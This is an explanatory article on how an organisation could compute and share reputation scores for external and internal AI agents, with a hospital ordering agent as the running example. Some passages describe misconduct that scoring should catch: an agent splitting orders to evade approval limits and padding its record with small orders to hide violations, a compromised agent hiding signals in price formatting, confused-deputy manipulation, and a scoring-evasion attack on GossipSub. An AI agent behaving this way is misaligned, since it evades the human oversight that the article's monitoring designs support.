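# Local reputation scores for AI agents: how a domain could compute them, share them and act on them

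## What a local reputation score is and what it is for

A local reputation score is one organisation's running estimate of how far it can rely on a given AI agent for a given kind of task. The organisation bases the estimate on the agent's record and uses it to decide what the agent may do next and how closely someone should watch it. An AI agent here means a software system that acts through tools with some independence, for example by querying databases, sending messages, filling in forms or placing orders. Most such agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

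Suppose a hospital runs a scheduling agent that books operating theatres, moves appointments when a surgeon falls ill and reserves equipment for each operation. The hospital chose the model, wrote its instructions, keeps the logs and can switch the agent off. A company that sells the hospital gloves, catheters and infusion sets has its own agent, which reads stock levels in the hospital's inventory system and submits replenishment orders to the hospital's purchasing system. The hospital did not build this agent, cannot read its instructions, and will know that the supplier has changed the underlying model only if the supplier says so.

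The hospital's systems make up a domain, meaning a set of systems under one owner's rules and administration. The scheduling agent is internal to that domain, and the ordering agent is external. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who answers for its conduct. The scheduling agent's principal is the hospital, and the ordering agent's is the supplier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that most security work on language-model agents assumes a single agent, or a group of agents inside one organisation and under one authority. That assumption doesn't hold here because the ordering agent acts for the supplier.

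### Identity, authorisation and behaviour

The hospital already has two tools for software it does not fully control: access control and monitoring. Access control fixes which systems and records an account can reach. The ordering agent, for example, can read stock levels and submit orders but cannot open patient files. Monitoring is finding out what the agent does with that access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as observing, measuring and verifying the state, progress and outcomes of a delegated task, and distinguishes checking the final result from tracking the steps that lead to it. A storekeeper can check the result with little effort by comparing Friday's delivery with Friday's order, but reading the agent's full log to track its steps takes a reviewer much more work. The hospital's monitoring intensity is the share of actions it reviews,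 together with the depth of each review.

Access control still lets an agent do harm within its permissions. An order for forty times the usual number of catheters is within the ordering agent's permissions. Ko and colleagues imagine a subtler case, in which a compromised procurement agent in one organisation writes a unit price sometimes as 12.45 and sometimes as 12.450. The extra zero signals an inventory agent in a second organisation to overstate the safety stock it needs, which gradually raises demand and benefits a third-party supplier. Every message passes the format check. A reputation score might well miss this too, since neither organisation's auditor sees both halves of the pattern. But cruder misconduct, such as orders that are slightly too large month after month, leaves evidence in the hospital's own records. Monitoring finds this evidence one piece at a time, and a score combines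 it.

An agent's identity, its permissions and its past behaviour are separate matters. Azzedin and Maheswaran (2002), in *Evolving and managing trust in grid computing systems*, grouped the first two together as verifying identity and authorisation, and treated monitoring behaviour and building a trust level from it as a different task. They complained that researchers had worked on identity and mostly neglected behaviour. In the hospital, a digital certificate shows that a message comes from the supplier's agent, a permissions list shows that the agent may order gloves, and only the order history shows whether its orders have been any good. The certificate can be genuine even when the agent is faulty or an outsider is steering it. Tomašev and colleagues call the second case the "confused deputy" problem, in which outsiders trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials, for instance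 through hostile content that it reads while working.

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) calls authentication and access control "hard security" and a community's collaborative policing of conduct "soft security", terms he takes from earlier work by Rasmussen and Jansson. He says soft security usually has no written policy to enforce, because the norms emerge from the community. A hospital, by contrast, has written purchasing rules, approval limits and data-protection rules, so it can count breaches. A local score is therefore a soft judgement about an agent's reliability, based partly on hard rules.

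### Reputation is a record, trust is a decision

Reputation is evidence about a party's past conduct, and trust is the judgment another party forms from that evidence and everything else it knows. Jøsang illustrates the difference, which everyday speech often blurs, with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker knows what others think but has private knowledge that outweighs it.

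Jøsang distinguishes two kinds of trust. Reliability trust is an estimate, such as a probability, of whether the other party will do what one depends on it to do. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on that party in a particular situation, given what might go wrong. He gives the example of an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. In a fire drill, a sensible person would refuse to climb down it because it might snap. In a real fire, the same person would use it, despite thinking it just as likely to snap, because the alternative is worse.

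A local score is an estimate, and a domain can make different decisions without changing it. A hospital could hold one score for an ordering agent and still let it order gloves unattended, require a pharmacist's signature on anaesthetics, and relax the signature requirement during a shortage when no other supplier has stock. A score combined with a threshold can look like a judgement of the agent alone, but the threshold also depends on the stakes.

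The literature does not use "reputation" and "trust" consistently. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on context. "Local reputation" is strictly an odd phrase under these definitions, because a local score begins as a private estimate from private records. It comes closer to their sense of reputation once domains share information about agents.

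### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked on a version of the hospital's problem more than twenty years ago, in grid computing. A grid pooled the machines of several institutions, so a task from one university might run on another's hardware. The task might interfere with other work on the machine, and the machine's owner might look at the task's data. In *Integrating Trust into Grid Resource Management Systems*, Azzedin and Maheswaran divided the grid into domains, each a set of resources and users under a single administrative authority. They kept a trust level for each pair of domains and each type of activity, so one domain might trust another to store data but not to run programs.

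They also wrote down how a domain should arrive at its level of trust. In simplified notation:

T = αD + βR

Here T is the trust that one party, x, places in another, y, at a given time and in a given context, c. D comes from x's own dealings with y, and R is the average of what other parties report about y. Both decrease with the time since the last dealing. To guard against allies who vouch for one another, x multiplies each report by a factor between 0 and 1 before averaging, and the factor is higher when the reporter has no alliance with y. The weights α and β set how much first-hand and second-hand evidence count. The formula applies unchanged when x is the hospital, y is the supplier's agent and c is the ordering of consumables. If β is zero, the hospital relies only on its own records, and much of the current debate over agent reputation is in effect about how large β should be.

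The grid model also used the result to decide how much protection a task needed. Each side of a transaction set a required trust level. If the offered level met the requirement, the task ran with no extra protection, and if it fell short, additional security had to make up the difference. Avoiding unnecessary protection saved time. On a fast network, Azzedin and Maheswaran measured 46 seconds for an ordinary copy of a 1,000-megabyte file and 138 seconds for an encrypted one. When they simulated schedulers that took trust into account, average completion times fell by between 23 and 40 percent.

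Those savings show what a scheduler gains if its trust values are right. They are not evidence that a record of past behaviour produces the right values, because the simulation used random numbers as trust levels. The paper lists deriving trust values from ongoing transactions among the problems still to solve. The savings also depend on a formula for the overhead of making up a shortfall, which includes a weight the paper acknowledges is arbitrary.

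Later grid researchers kept the general design but disagreed about the details. *Proposed platform for improving grid security by trust management system* (2009) objects that Azzedin and Maheswaran's calculation tries to include every domain on the network, so the computing burden grows with the number of domains. In *Purging of Untrustworthy Recommendations from a Grid*, Kumar, Kumar and Ramachandram (2012) gave the most weight to a party's own experience, less to reports from its own domain and the least to reports from other domains. They gave newcomers a middle starting score, because nobody would ever pick a newcomer that started at zero, and starting at one would give a malicious newcomer a chance to do harm. Their test was again a simulation, with 15 entities in four domains.

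Online marketplaces were meanwhile using reputation among real strangers. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) defined a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour. eBay's buyer and seller ratings were among the earliest and best known examples. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. Traders left feedback more than half the time, although they gained nothing directly by doing so. Feedback profiles predicted later performance, but eBay's headline figure, the net feedback score, was far from the best predictor in the data. Almost all the feedback was positive, well beyond what the researchers thought reasonable. The ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other were also highly correlated, so they are hard to treat as independent judgements.

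This is better evidence than the grid simulations because real people were dealing with real sellers. But it concerns people and shops rather than AI agents, and a single company ran the ratings for everyone. No such company exists in the hospital's case, so each domain would have to keep its own records.

Ko and colleagues apply the idea to language-model agents. They worry about teams that form on the fly across organisations, where an unvetted member may join in the middle of a task. They suggest a "trust ledger", a learned component in which each agent scores each of its peers and updates the scores in real time, based on the consistency of the peer's messages, its error rate and its rule violations. The system would quarantine or demote low-trust peers, and give high-trust peers priority in message routing or even temporary leadership of the team. Reinforcement learning would tune the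 ledger, with rewards for task success and a bonus for blocking anomalies. Agents would also pass each other signed "trust snapshots", so that newcomers could get started without anyone disclosing private logs.

Ko and colleagues propose all of this in one paragraph of a list of "possible directions" and report no experiment on it. They do not specify what a snapshot contains, how many errors weigh as much as one rule violation, or why a recipient should believe the signer. They also have each agent keep its own ledger, whereas a hospital would more naturally keep one for the whole domain, which its staff could inspect and correct.

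### What goes into a score and what comes out

Together, these proposals suggest a score with three inputs. The first is the agent's past behaviour on the task, such as whether the ordering agent's quantities matched actual use, how often it ordered twice and whether it corrected its mistakes. The second is how closely it follows the hospital's rules, which needs a separate measure because an agent can complete a task by breaking a rule. For example, if the hospital requires a manager's approval above a certain sum, the agent might split one large order into two that each fall below the limit. The gloves would still arrive on time, so a score based only on deliveries would rise. The third input is reports from other domains. A second hospital might report, for instance, that the same agent tried to read records it didn't need. The calculation can be simple. The beta score, a standard method,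 turns counts of good and bad events into an estimate. Domains can share reports as verifiable credentials, which are signed statements whose origin the recipient can check.

The score helps to set the agent's permissions, such as the largest order it can place without a human signature, and how closely the domain monitors it. Tomašev and colleagues call the general arrangement graduated authority. In their framework, which is also a proposal, low-trust agents work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention.

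The hospital can score its own scheduling agent in the same way, with far better evidence because it holds the complete logs. If that score drops, the hospital can also rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the model. It can do little more with the supplier's agent than restrict it, complain about it or refuse to deal with it.

There are four positions on how much of this is a good idea:

- A domain should score agents from its own records, because it can check those records and they concern its own tasks and rules.
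- Domains should share reports, because a newcomer has no local record and an agent that misbehaved in one hospital could otherwise start afresh in the next.
- A domain should let the score set permissions and monitoring, so that reviewers spend their time on agents whose records are thin or bad.
- A domain should not rest authority on a track record at all, because an agent can behave well while the stakes are low and the software behind a familiar name can change.

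The first three are compatible, and many designs combine them. The last is an objection to all of them, and its strength depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, when the supplier can replace the model overnight and the next order may be unlike any before it. The second is whether a bad record has any consequences for an AI agent. A human seller with bad ratings loses income, but software has no livelihood to protect, so any deterrent has to affect the principal, who may be able to register the agent again under a new name. The third is whether the hospital can believe what other domains report, when a reporter may be careless, apply different rules or be a friend of the supplier.

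## The case for a score each domain computes from its own records

The hospital is better placed than anyone else to judge how the supplier's ordering agent behaves there. It wrote the rules the agent has to follow, its own systems record what the agent does, and it bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

The same conduct can be acceptable in one organisation and a violation in another. Suppose the hospital requires a manager's approval for orders above £5,000, while a neighbouring hospital requires it only above £20,000. An unapproved order for £8,000 would break the first hospital's rules but is allowed at the second, so a clean record at the second is weak evidence that the agent respects approval limits.

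The hospital can also check its own records. Ko and colleagues observe that each organisation keeps separate logs, with its own retention policies and auditing tools, and that contracts or regulations may forbid sharing them. They treat this as a security problem, because nobody can trace an event across several organisations. It also favours local scoring, because if the supplier disputes an entry, the hospital can pull up the purchase order behind it, which it usually can't do with an entry in someone else's log.

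The hospital also bears the losses. If the agent orders too few catheters, the hospital postpones operations, so it has a reason to keep the score accurate and can set each penalty according to the loss the violation causes. A hospital that keeps its score private also has no reason to flatter the supplier, unlike eBay's traders, who rated each other in public and gave almost entirely positive feedback. False complaints from rivals or false praise from allies can't change a private score. The agent can still try to manipulate the score, but only through what it does inside the hospital.

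The drawback is that the hospital learns only from its own experience. It may have to suffer a loss before it has any evidence against an agent, and it has no evidence at all about an agent that arrived yesterday.

### From log entries to labelled events

To build the score, the hospital first has to decide what counts as one event. A single order is the natural unit, but the agent can split a large order in two to stay below the approval limit, and each half looks fine on its own. Ko and colleagues describe a similar problem with confidential data. An outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Each answer passes inspection, but together they reveal that person's pay. The log therefore needs enough detail for the hospital to group related actions before it labels them.

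*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a standard entry for such a log. The framework is for marketplaces where agents compete for software work, but the entry would suit a hospital. It lists the agent, the task, the checking procedure and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later disputes, reversals or penalties. The last field allows corrections. If the supplier shows that a duplicate order came from a fault in the hospital's own software, the hospital should change the original label and recompute the score. If it instead added a good mark to offset the wrong one, the record would still show a violation that never happened.

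Rule checks can label most events. A short program compares each order with the approval limit, the list of permitted products and the delivery schedule. Such checks need little enough computation to run on every order, and they treat identical orders identically, but they work only for rules that can be written as precise tests. A rule like "order no more than the ward is likely to need" calls for judgement, and the hospital could use a second language model as the judge. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge in a system that combines answers from several agents. The judge is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. People are the slowest and most expensive labellers, so it makes sense to keep them for serious accusations, disputes and samples of the other labellers' work.

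These labels don't deserve equal confidence. Chishti and colleagues rank checking procedures by how informative they are and how hard they are to fool. For software, they rank automated code inspection below automated tests, and automated tests below an expert who tries to break the program. The ranking isn't numerical, so a domain must still decide how many passed automated checks should count as much as one expert review.

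Some events should get no label. An order that fails because the purchasing system was offline is no evidence about the agent's conduct. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues' system can't extract an answer from an agent's response, it leaves the agent's quality and suspicion records unchanged. The hospital should also leave out orders that nobody checked, because counting them as compliant would make the score rise fastest when supervision was weakest.

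A label can also measure the wrong thing. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base and vote on what to include. An agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision and loses reputation when it doesn't, even if the agent was right and the majority was wrong. The hospital doesn't need to use agreement as a substitute for good conduct because it has written rules to compare conduct with.

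### Computing the score

Once the hospital has labels, it can compute the beta score, which Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. With r compliant events and s violations, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the average of a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The distribution is a curve over every possible compliance rate from 0 to 1, and its height shows how plausible each rate is given the record. The extra 1 and 2 act like starting every agent with one imaginary compliant event and one imaginary violation. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and a single good order raises it to 0.67 instead of 1.

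Suppose the hospital has checked 40 of the supplier's orders, and the agent followed the rules in 38. It once left out a required budget code, which the hospital treats as minor, and once split an order to avoid the manager's approval, which the hospital treats as serious. Without weighting, the score is (38 + 1) / (38 + 2 + 2) = 39/42, or 0.93. If the orders are alike and independent, 0.93 is also the estimated probability that the next order will comply.

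The hospital may want a dodged approval to count more than a missing code. It can give the missing code a weight of 1 and the dodged approval a weight of 5, which makes s equal to 6 and lowers the score to 39/46, or 0.85. The hospital has to choose these weights itself, and a weight of 5 means it considers one dodged approval as bad as five missing codes.

The weighted score of 0.85 is no longer a probability but an index that combines how often violations occur with how bad they are. It can rank agents scored with the same weights, but a manager who reads it as a forecast would expect violations in 15 percent of orders, when the agent broke a rule in 2 of 40, or 5 percent. A hospital that wants a forecast can estimate the rate of serious violations separately. One serious violation in 40 orders gives an estimate of 2/42, about 5 percent, though with so few orders the true rate could plausibly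 be as high as 11 percent. A pharmacist deciding whether to let the agent order anaesthetics would probably find those two percentages more useful than the index.

The score also needs a measure of uncertainty, because 0.85 after 40 orders deserves less confidence than 0.85 after 4,000. Writing a for r + 1 and b for s + 1, the standard deviation of the beta distribution is

√( ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)) )

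With a = 39 and b = 7, the standard deviation is 0.052. Under a normal approximation, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound lies 1.645 standard deviations below the score, at about 0.76. The exact beta distribution has a longer left tail and gives about 0.75. A cautious domain would act on the lower bound, which rises as evidence accumulates even if the agent's conduct stays the same. With weights, this bound is only a rough guide, because the formula treats a serious violation that the hospital saw once as five separate observations.

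Old evidence should also count for less, because the supplier may have changed the agent since. Johnson multiplies both parameters, a and b, by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the time since the agent was last active. In his simulation the factor falls by about 1 percent per round, so evidence loses half its weight after roughly 69 rounds. He doesn't claim this rate is the best one. Because both parameters shrink by the same factor, an inactive agent's score stays the same while the uncertainty around it grows. If the hospital halved both parameters, the score would stay at 0.85 and the lower bound would fall from 0.76 to 0.73.

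Alternatively, the hospital could fade only the counts r and s and leave the starting values alone. The score itself would then drift back towards 0.5 during a long absence. This seems better for the ordering agent, because an agent that returns after two years may have little in common with the earlier one except its name. Either way, fading limits how much evidence an agent can build up. If each new order reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1 percent, the whole record never counts for more than 100 orders. Recent conduct then keeps its influence, but even an agent with a spotless record eventually sees its lower bound stop rising.

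The table shows how these choices change the result. All lower bounds use the normal approximation, and the faded row applies fading only to the counts.

| Version of the record | r | s | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both violations have weight 1 | 38 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The serious violation has weight 5 | 38 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Weighted, with the counts faded by half | 19 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
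| Weighted, with ten times as many orders of each kind | 380 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The hospital withdraws the serious label | 39 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Some evidence from simulation suggests that scores of this kind improve decisions. Johnson simulated 100 agents, with seven types of behaviour, that voted on which contributions to accept. Weighting their votes by reputation raised precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance, by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 points under severe adversity. His weights combined a local beta score with a measure of trust across the whole network, so the gains can't be attributed to the local score alone.

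### How labelling errors enter the score

The last row of the table shows how much can depend on one label. If the split order was actually two genuine requests from different wards, the lower bound rises from 0.76 to 0.90. A severity weight multiplies labelling errors as well as violations, which is a good reason to have a person confirm every serious label before it counts toward the score.

Small, routine errors are harder to notice. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of its orders, and the hospital's checks catch 80 percent of violations but also flag 3 percent of compliant orders. In 1,000 orders, the checks catch 16 of the 20 violations and also flag about 29 of the 980 compliant orders. The log therefore lists about 45 violations, and almost two-thirds of them are false. For a well-behaved agent, the score may mostly measure the checks' false alarms. More data won't help,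 because it will only narrow the uncertainty range around the wrong number.

The hospital can correct for this if it knows its error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed violation rate, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (0.045 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2 percent, which matches the true rate. To measure the error rates, the hospital needs cases whose labels it already knows. Ko and colleagues suggest testing a security filter by regularly sending it a standard set of known attacks and harmless prompts. The hospital could do the same with mock orders. It would need to update the estimates regularly, since a supplier that learns what the checks look for can adapt to them.

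With a model judge, the hospital can also record uncertainty directly. When Zhang and colleagues tested a beta score for comparison with their own system, they let each event count partly as good and partly as bad. An order that the judge rates 80 percent likely to comply would add 0.8 to r and 0.2 to s. This works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate on average, so that about 80 percent of such orders comply. If the judge gives every order from a flawless agent a probability of only 0.9, the agent's score settles at 0.9, and the judge's uncertainty becomes indistinguishable from misconduct by the agent. Sending uncertain cases to a person avoids this but takes up that person's time.

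### Good work should not buy off violations

Even if every label were correct, enough good conduct could make up for almost any bad conduct, because the beta score is an average. The ordering agent's score was 39/41, or 0.95, before it split an order. That serious violation lowered the score to 0.85, and another 98 compliant orders would return it to 0.95. An agent that places one small glove order a day would need about three months. It could get there sooner, without breaking any rule, by ordering half as many gloves twice as often.

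But the glove orders are no evidence that the agent will respect the approval limit next time, because they are too small to reach it. An agent that places 1,000 flawless small orders and evades approval on all 10 of its large ones has broken the rule every time it applied. With a weight of 5 per violation, its score is still 1,001/1,052, or 0.95, and its lower bound is 0.94. A heavier weight would only increase the number of small orders needed to hide the violations.

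The same problem has arisen in a working network. Ethereum and the storage network Filecoin use GossipSub, a protocol for passing messages between computers. For each topic of message, a node sends full messages to a small group of neighbours and tells others only which messages it has. This uses less bandwidth than sending everything to everyone, but it leaves a node dependent on a few neighbours, any of which might withhold messages. Each node therefore scores its neighbours from what it observes and never shares the scores. Every second, by default, it drops neighbours whose scores are below zero.

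In simplified form, the score is

score = min(cap, sum over topics of topic weight × (rewards − penalties)) + general adjustments

A neighbour gains points by staying connected for a long time and by being among the first to deliver new messages. It loses points if it delivers too few messages, fails to supply one it advertised, or sends invalid ones. The penalty for delivering too few grows with the square of the shortfall. The general adjustments cover conduct not tied to any topic, such as trying to reconnect too soon after being dropped. Most of the counters fade over time, at rates each application sets. When a node drops a neighbour for delivering too little, it adds the shortfall to a separate counter that survives the disconnection, so the neighbour can't clear its record by reconnecting straight away.

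GossipSub did well in early tests. Its developers at Protocol Labs and the audit firm Least Authority emulated a network of 1,000 honest nodes and 4,000 malicious ones, and every attack they had programmed failed. These tests used only one topic, however. Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, took a different approach. They wrote a mathematical model of the protocol for a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs and can search for counterexamples. Then they asked whether the score had four properties:

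- If a neighbour keeps performing badly in any topic, its overall score eventually stops being positive.
- If a neighbour misbehaves, its score falls.
- If a neighbour behaves well, its score does not fall.
- Neighbours that appear to behave identically get identical scores.

The guarantees for good behaviour and equal treatment held under every configuration. Both guarantees about bad behaviour failed under the settings of Ethereum's Eth2.0 network. *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Filecoin's settings satisfied all four guarantees by compromising important functions of the protocol. Filecoin had set the weights of two penalties for poor delivery to zero.

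In one counterexample from Eth2.0, a neighbour had a positive overall score despite a delivery count of 1 in one topic, with counts above 320 in three others. The researchers built attacks from such cases. Typically, the attacker shares four topics with its victim, delivers normally in two and withholds everything in the other two. They simulated this on maps of three Ethereum test networks with between 446 and 1,355 nodes. After the first update, the network returned to the same state at every later one, so they concluded that the attack could continue forever without the victim dropping the attacker. By combining several attackers, they could cut a node off or split the network. The developers of GossipSub, Filecoin and Eth2.0 confirmed the attacks, and the GossipSub developers were still working on a fix when the paper came out in 2023.

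This failure came from the formula, not from the use of local records. The victim's own counters held all the evidence it needed, broken down by topic, but the formula lost that evidence by adding the topics together. The cap limits how much credit a neighbour can earn, but the specification has no guidance on where to set it. The earlier tests could not have exposed the problem because they used a network with one topic, where an attacker has nowhere else to earn credit.

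A hospital can similarly test its own formula before relying on it. It can invent agents that behave well in most respects but persistently badly in one, such as the agent with 1,000 glove orders, and check whether their scores ever fall far enough to change how the hospital treats them. The comparison with GossipSub is limited because counting messages is much easier than judging purchases, and a node can replace a neighbour more easily than a hospital can replace a supplier.

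### Separate records for suspicion and for kinds of task

One remedy is to keep suspicious conduct out of the average. Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep for systems that combine several agents' answers to the same question and give some agents more influence than others. MiniRep keeps separate records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour. The recent-quality record drops quickly after a poor answer and recovers slowly after a good one. The suspicion record takes the highest of several warning signs, so a low reading on one cannot cancel a high reading on another.

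When the detector flags an answer, the agent enters a cooldown of at least three tasks, which alone cuts its historical weight to less than a hundredth of its usual value. Time alone does little to reduce the suspicion. The agent must first give three acceptable answers in a row, after which each further acceptable answer makes the suspicion fade faster. MiniRep still combines quality and suspicion in the final weight, so a good record can offset some suspicion, but the penalties are so steep that it cannot easily outweigh a recent flag.

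Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a plain beta score with no fading and no suspicion record. Each experiment had 100 tasks and ten agents, three of them controlled by an attacker. The tasks came from competition mathematics, Python programming or labelling the emotions in short texts. For each subject, they tried 112 combinations of attack, team and choice of compromised agents.

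In mathematics, MiniRep averaged 61.95 percent accuracy under attack, against 54.37 percent for the beta score, the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 combinations. In programming, it led the best alternative by only 0.23 points. In emotion labelling, it came first on exact matches but behind the beta score on a measure that gives partial credit.

These results only weakly support a separate suspicion record, and the arithmetic of the glove orders is still the better argument for one. Unlike the other methods, MiniRep has a judge examine each answer before deciding how much it should count, and the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from this step. The mathematics results suggest that most of it may, since MiniRep was already well ahead when nobody was attacking and then lost 4.80 points under attack, while the beta score lost only 0.88. The researchers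 also describe their figures as point estimates and do not claim statistical significance.

In AgentReputation, Chishti and colleagues propose giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, with only the relevant card counting when the agent applies for a job. Their example is a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, but its security card lists only ten tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. A newer candidate has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85 percent of the audits. A single score would probably rank the first candidate higher, but the separate cards rank the newer one higher because debugging is not evidence of auditing skill and expert reviews count for more than automated scans.

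Separate cards are not enough, because the choice of candidate also depends on how much each kind of verification counts. If the experienced debugger passed all ten of its scans and each pass counted in full, its exact lower bound for security work would be 0.76, and it would rank above the newer candidate, at 0.71, on weaker evidence. If each scan counted for only a third of an expert review, the debugger's bound would fall to 0.50. The framework does not set this weight, and Chishti and colleagues list measuring the strength of verification among the problems still to solve. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

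Dividing the record also leaves less evidence in each part. Suppose the ordering agent has placed six orders for surgical implants, all flawless. Its exact lower bound for implants alone is 0.65, below the 0.76 for all its orders together, even though those include a serious violation. If the hospital made its categories too fine, no agent would build up enough evidence in any of them.

A sensible compromise is to record competence by kind of task and serious misconduct across all tasks. An agent may estimate quantities well for gloves but not for implants, so those records should stay separate. Evading a manager's approval or trying to open patient files is a reason for caution whatever the agent was ordering, so such misconduct should appear next to every card. The hospital would then consider both records, without adding them up, before deciding what the agent may do. GossipSub already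 distinguished conduct within a topic from general conduct, but its trouble came from combining everything into one total.

### Scoring the hospital's own agents

Because the hospital holds the complete logs of its own scheduling agent, it can replay a difficult morning in a test environment to see whether a mistake was a fluke. It also knows when it has changed the model, and can give the old evidence less weight from that day instead of reducing it gradually. Ko and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of tests each time an agent's model is updated and recording the pass rate, which would give the new version a small record before it handles a real operating list.

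Richer logs expose more violations, so an agent the hospital watches closely can look worse than one that breaks rules just as often. Suppose the scheduling and ordering agents each break a rule in 4 percent of their tasks. If the hospital catches 90 percent of the scheduling agent's violations and half of the ordering agent's, it will record rates of 3.6 percent and 2 percent. The hospital therefore can't directly compare scores for internal and external agents unless it corrects for how much it can see of each.

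The people who label the events may bias the score in the other direction. The department that chose the scheduling agent, paid for it and persuaded the surgeons to use it has a reason to describe a double-booked theatre as a teething problem, but no such reason to excuse the supplier. Bearing the losses is meant to give the hospital a reason to label events honestly, but that works poorly when one department writes the labels and another department's patients wait. Chishti and colleagues worry about a similar problem in marketplaces, where agents and the parties who verify their work could collude to inflate reputations. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others check independently. In the hospital, an audit team from outside the department could label a random sample of the agent's bookings and compare its labels with the department's.

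It also helps if the labellers don't know whose work they are judging. Zhang and colleagues withheld the agent's identity and the name of its underlying model from their judge. The hospital could remove names from log extracts before reviewing them, although a reviewer will often guess the agent from the task. If the hospital uses a model as the judge, it should avoid the model that runs the scheduling agent. Johnson points out that agents built on the same model do not give independent assessments, so the judge may well approve mistakes it would have made itself.

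## The case for sharing reports between domains

The hospital has only 40 checked orders from the supplier's agent, and many domains will have even fewer, because each domain sees only a small part of what an external agent with many customers does. Suppose the ordering agent evades an approval rule in one order out of every hundred. A hospital that checks 40 orders has a 33 percent chance of seeing this at least once. If ten hospitals check 40 orders each, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of them will see it, but the others benefit only if that hospital tells them.

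Sharing also warns hospitals earlier. At the same rate of one evasion per 100 orders, a hospital on its own would place about 100 orders on average before it had any evidence. If ten hospitals order at the same pace and share what they find, the first evidence appears when each has placed about ten. One hospital bears the loss, and the other nine have time to tighten their checks. The gain is largest for a hospital that has never dealt with the agent, because without any record the exact lower bound of the beta score is only 0.05, whether the agent is good or bad.

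This head start depends on the hospitals running into the problem at different times. If the supplier updates the agent for every customer on the same night, all ten hospitals get the faulty version at once, and a report that takes a week to check and send reaches the others after they have already had a week of bad orders. Sharing works better against misconduct that is rare or takes a long time to become visible.

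Reporting also takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to others. eBay's traders often left feedback anyway, which is encouraging, but clicking a rating is far less work than documenting a purchasing violation.

### Averaging what others report

Once reports arrive, the hospital has to combine them with its own evidence. Kumar and colleagues, who worked on grid computing, used a weighted sum with three parts:

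trust = w₁ × DT + w₂ × ITSD + w₃ × ITOD

DT is direct trust, which comes from the party's own dealings. ITSD is the average of reports from the same domain, and ITOD is the average of reports from other domains. The weights add up to 1 and decrease from w₁ to w₃.

In the hospital, the purchasing office might hold the direct record of the agent, while the pharmacy reports from inside the same domain and other hospitals report from outside it. Suppose these three sources have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the purchasing office's score for the agent is 0.85, the pharmacy's is 0.80 and the other hospitals' average is 0.95, the combined score is 0.845.

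Kumar and colleagues multiply each report by a credibility factor before averaging the reports. The factor rises with the reporter's recent activity, its popularity as a partner, and how closely its ratings agree with other reporters' ratings. They measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two reporters rank the same parties, and they treat a reporter that disagrees with the rest as untrustworthy. In a test of ten transactions, their method rejected two that an older model had approved, and each involved one of the two entities giving false information.

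But the first hospital to notice a new kind of misconduct also disagrees with everyone else. Its credibility would fall when its report was most useful, and recover only after the others had suffered the same loss. A warning system needs a way to check a lone dissenter's evidence before lowering the dissenter's credibility. The test did not include a case in which the lone dissenter was right.

Another problem is that the fixed weights don't account for how much evidence the hospital has. The formula gives the same 0.845 whether the purchasing office has seen four orders or 4,000. For an agent the hospital has never dealt with, DT, the hospital's own opinion, is the default 0.5 but still gets the most weight, so even perfect reports from everyone else can raise the total only to 0.70.

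### Adding discounted counts

The beta score avoids this problem because it starts from counts, and counts can be added together. The hospital multiplies each reporter's counts by a weight between 0 and 1, then adds them to its own:

r = own compliant events + sum of (weight × reported compliant events)

s = own violations + sum of (weight × reported violations)

Suppose hospital B reports 90 good orders and 10 bad ones from the same ordering agent, and clinic C reports 200 good and none bad. The receiving hospital gives hospital B's evidence a weight of 0.5 because B has similar rules and its earlier reports have proved reliable. It gives clinic C's evidence a weight of 0.1 because C has never explained how it checks orders, and the supplier's parent company owns a share of the clinic.

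The hospital's own record has 38 compliant orders and a weighted violation total of 6. Hospital B adds 45 and 5, and clinic C adds 20 and 0. The totals are r = 103 and s = 11, so the score is 104/116, or 0.90. The lower bound rises from 0.76 to about 0.85.

| Evidence counted | r | s | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own orders only | 38 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Own orders, B at 0.5 | 83 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
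| Own orders, B at 0.5, C at 0.1 | 103 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Own orders, B at 0.5, C in full | 283 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
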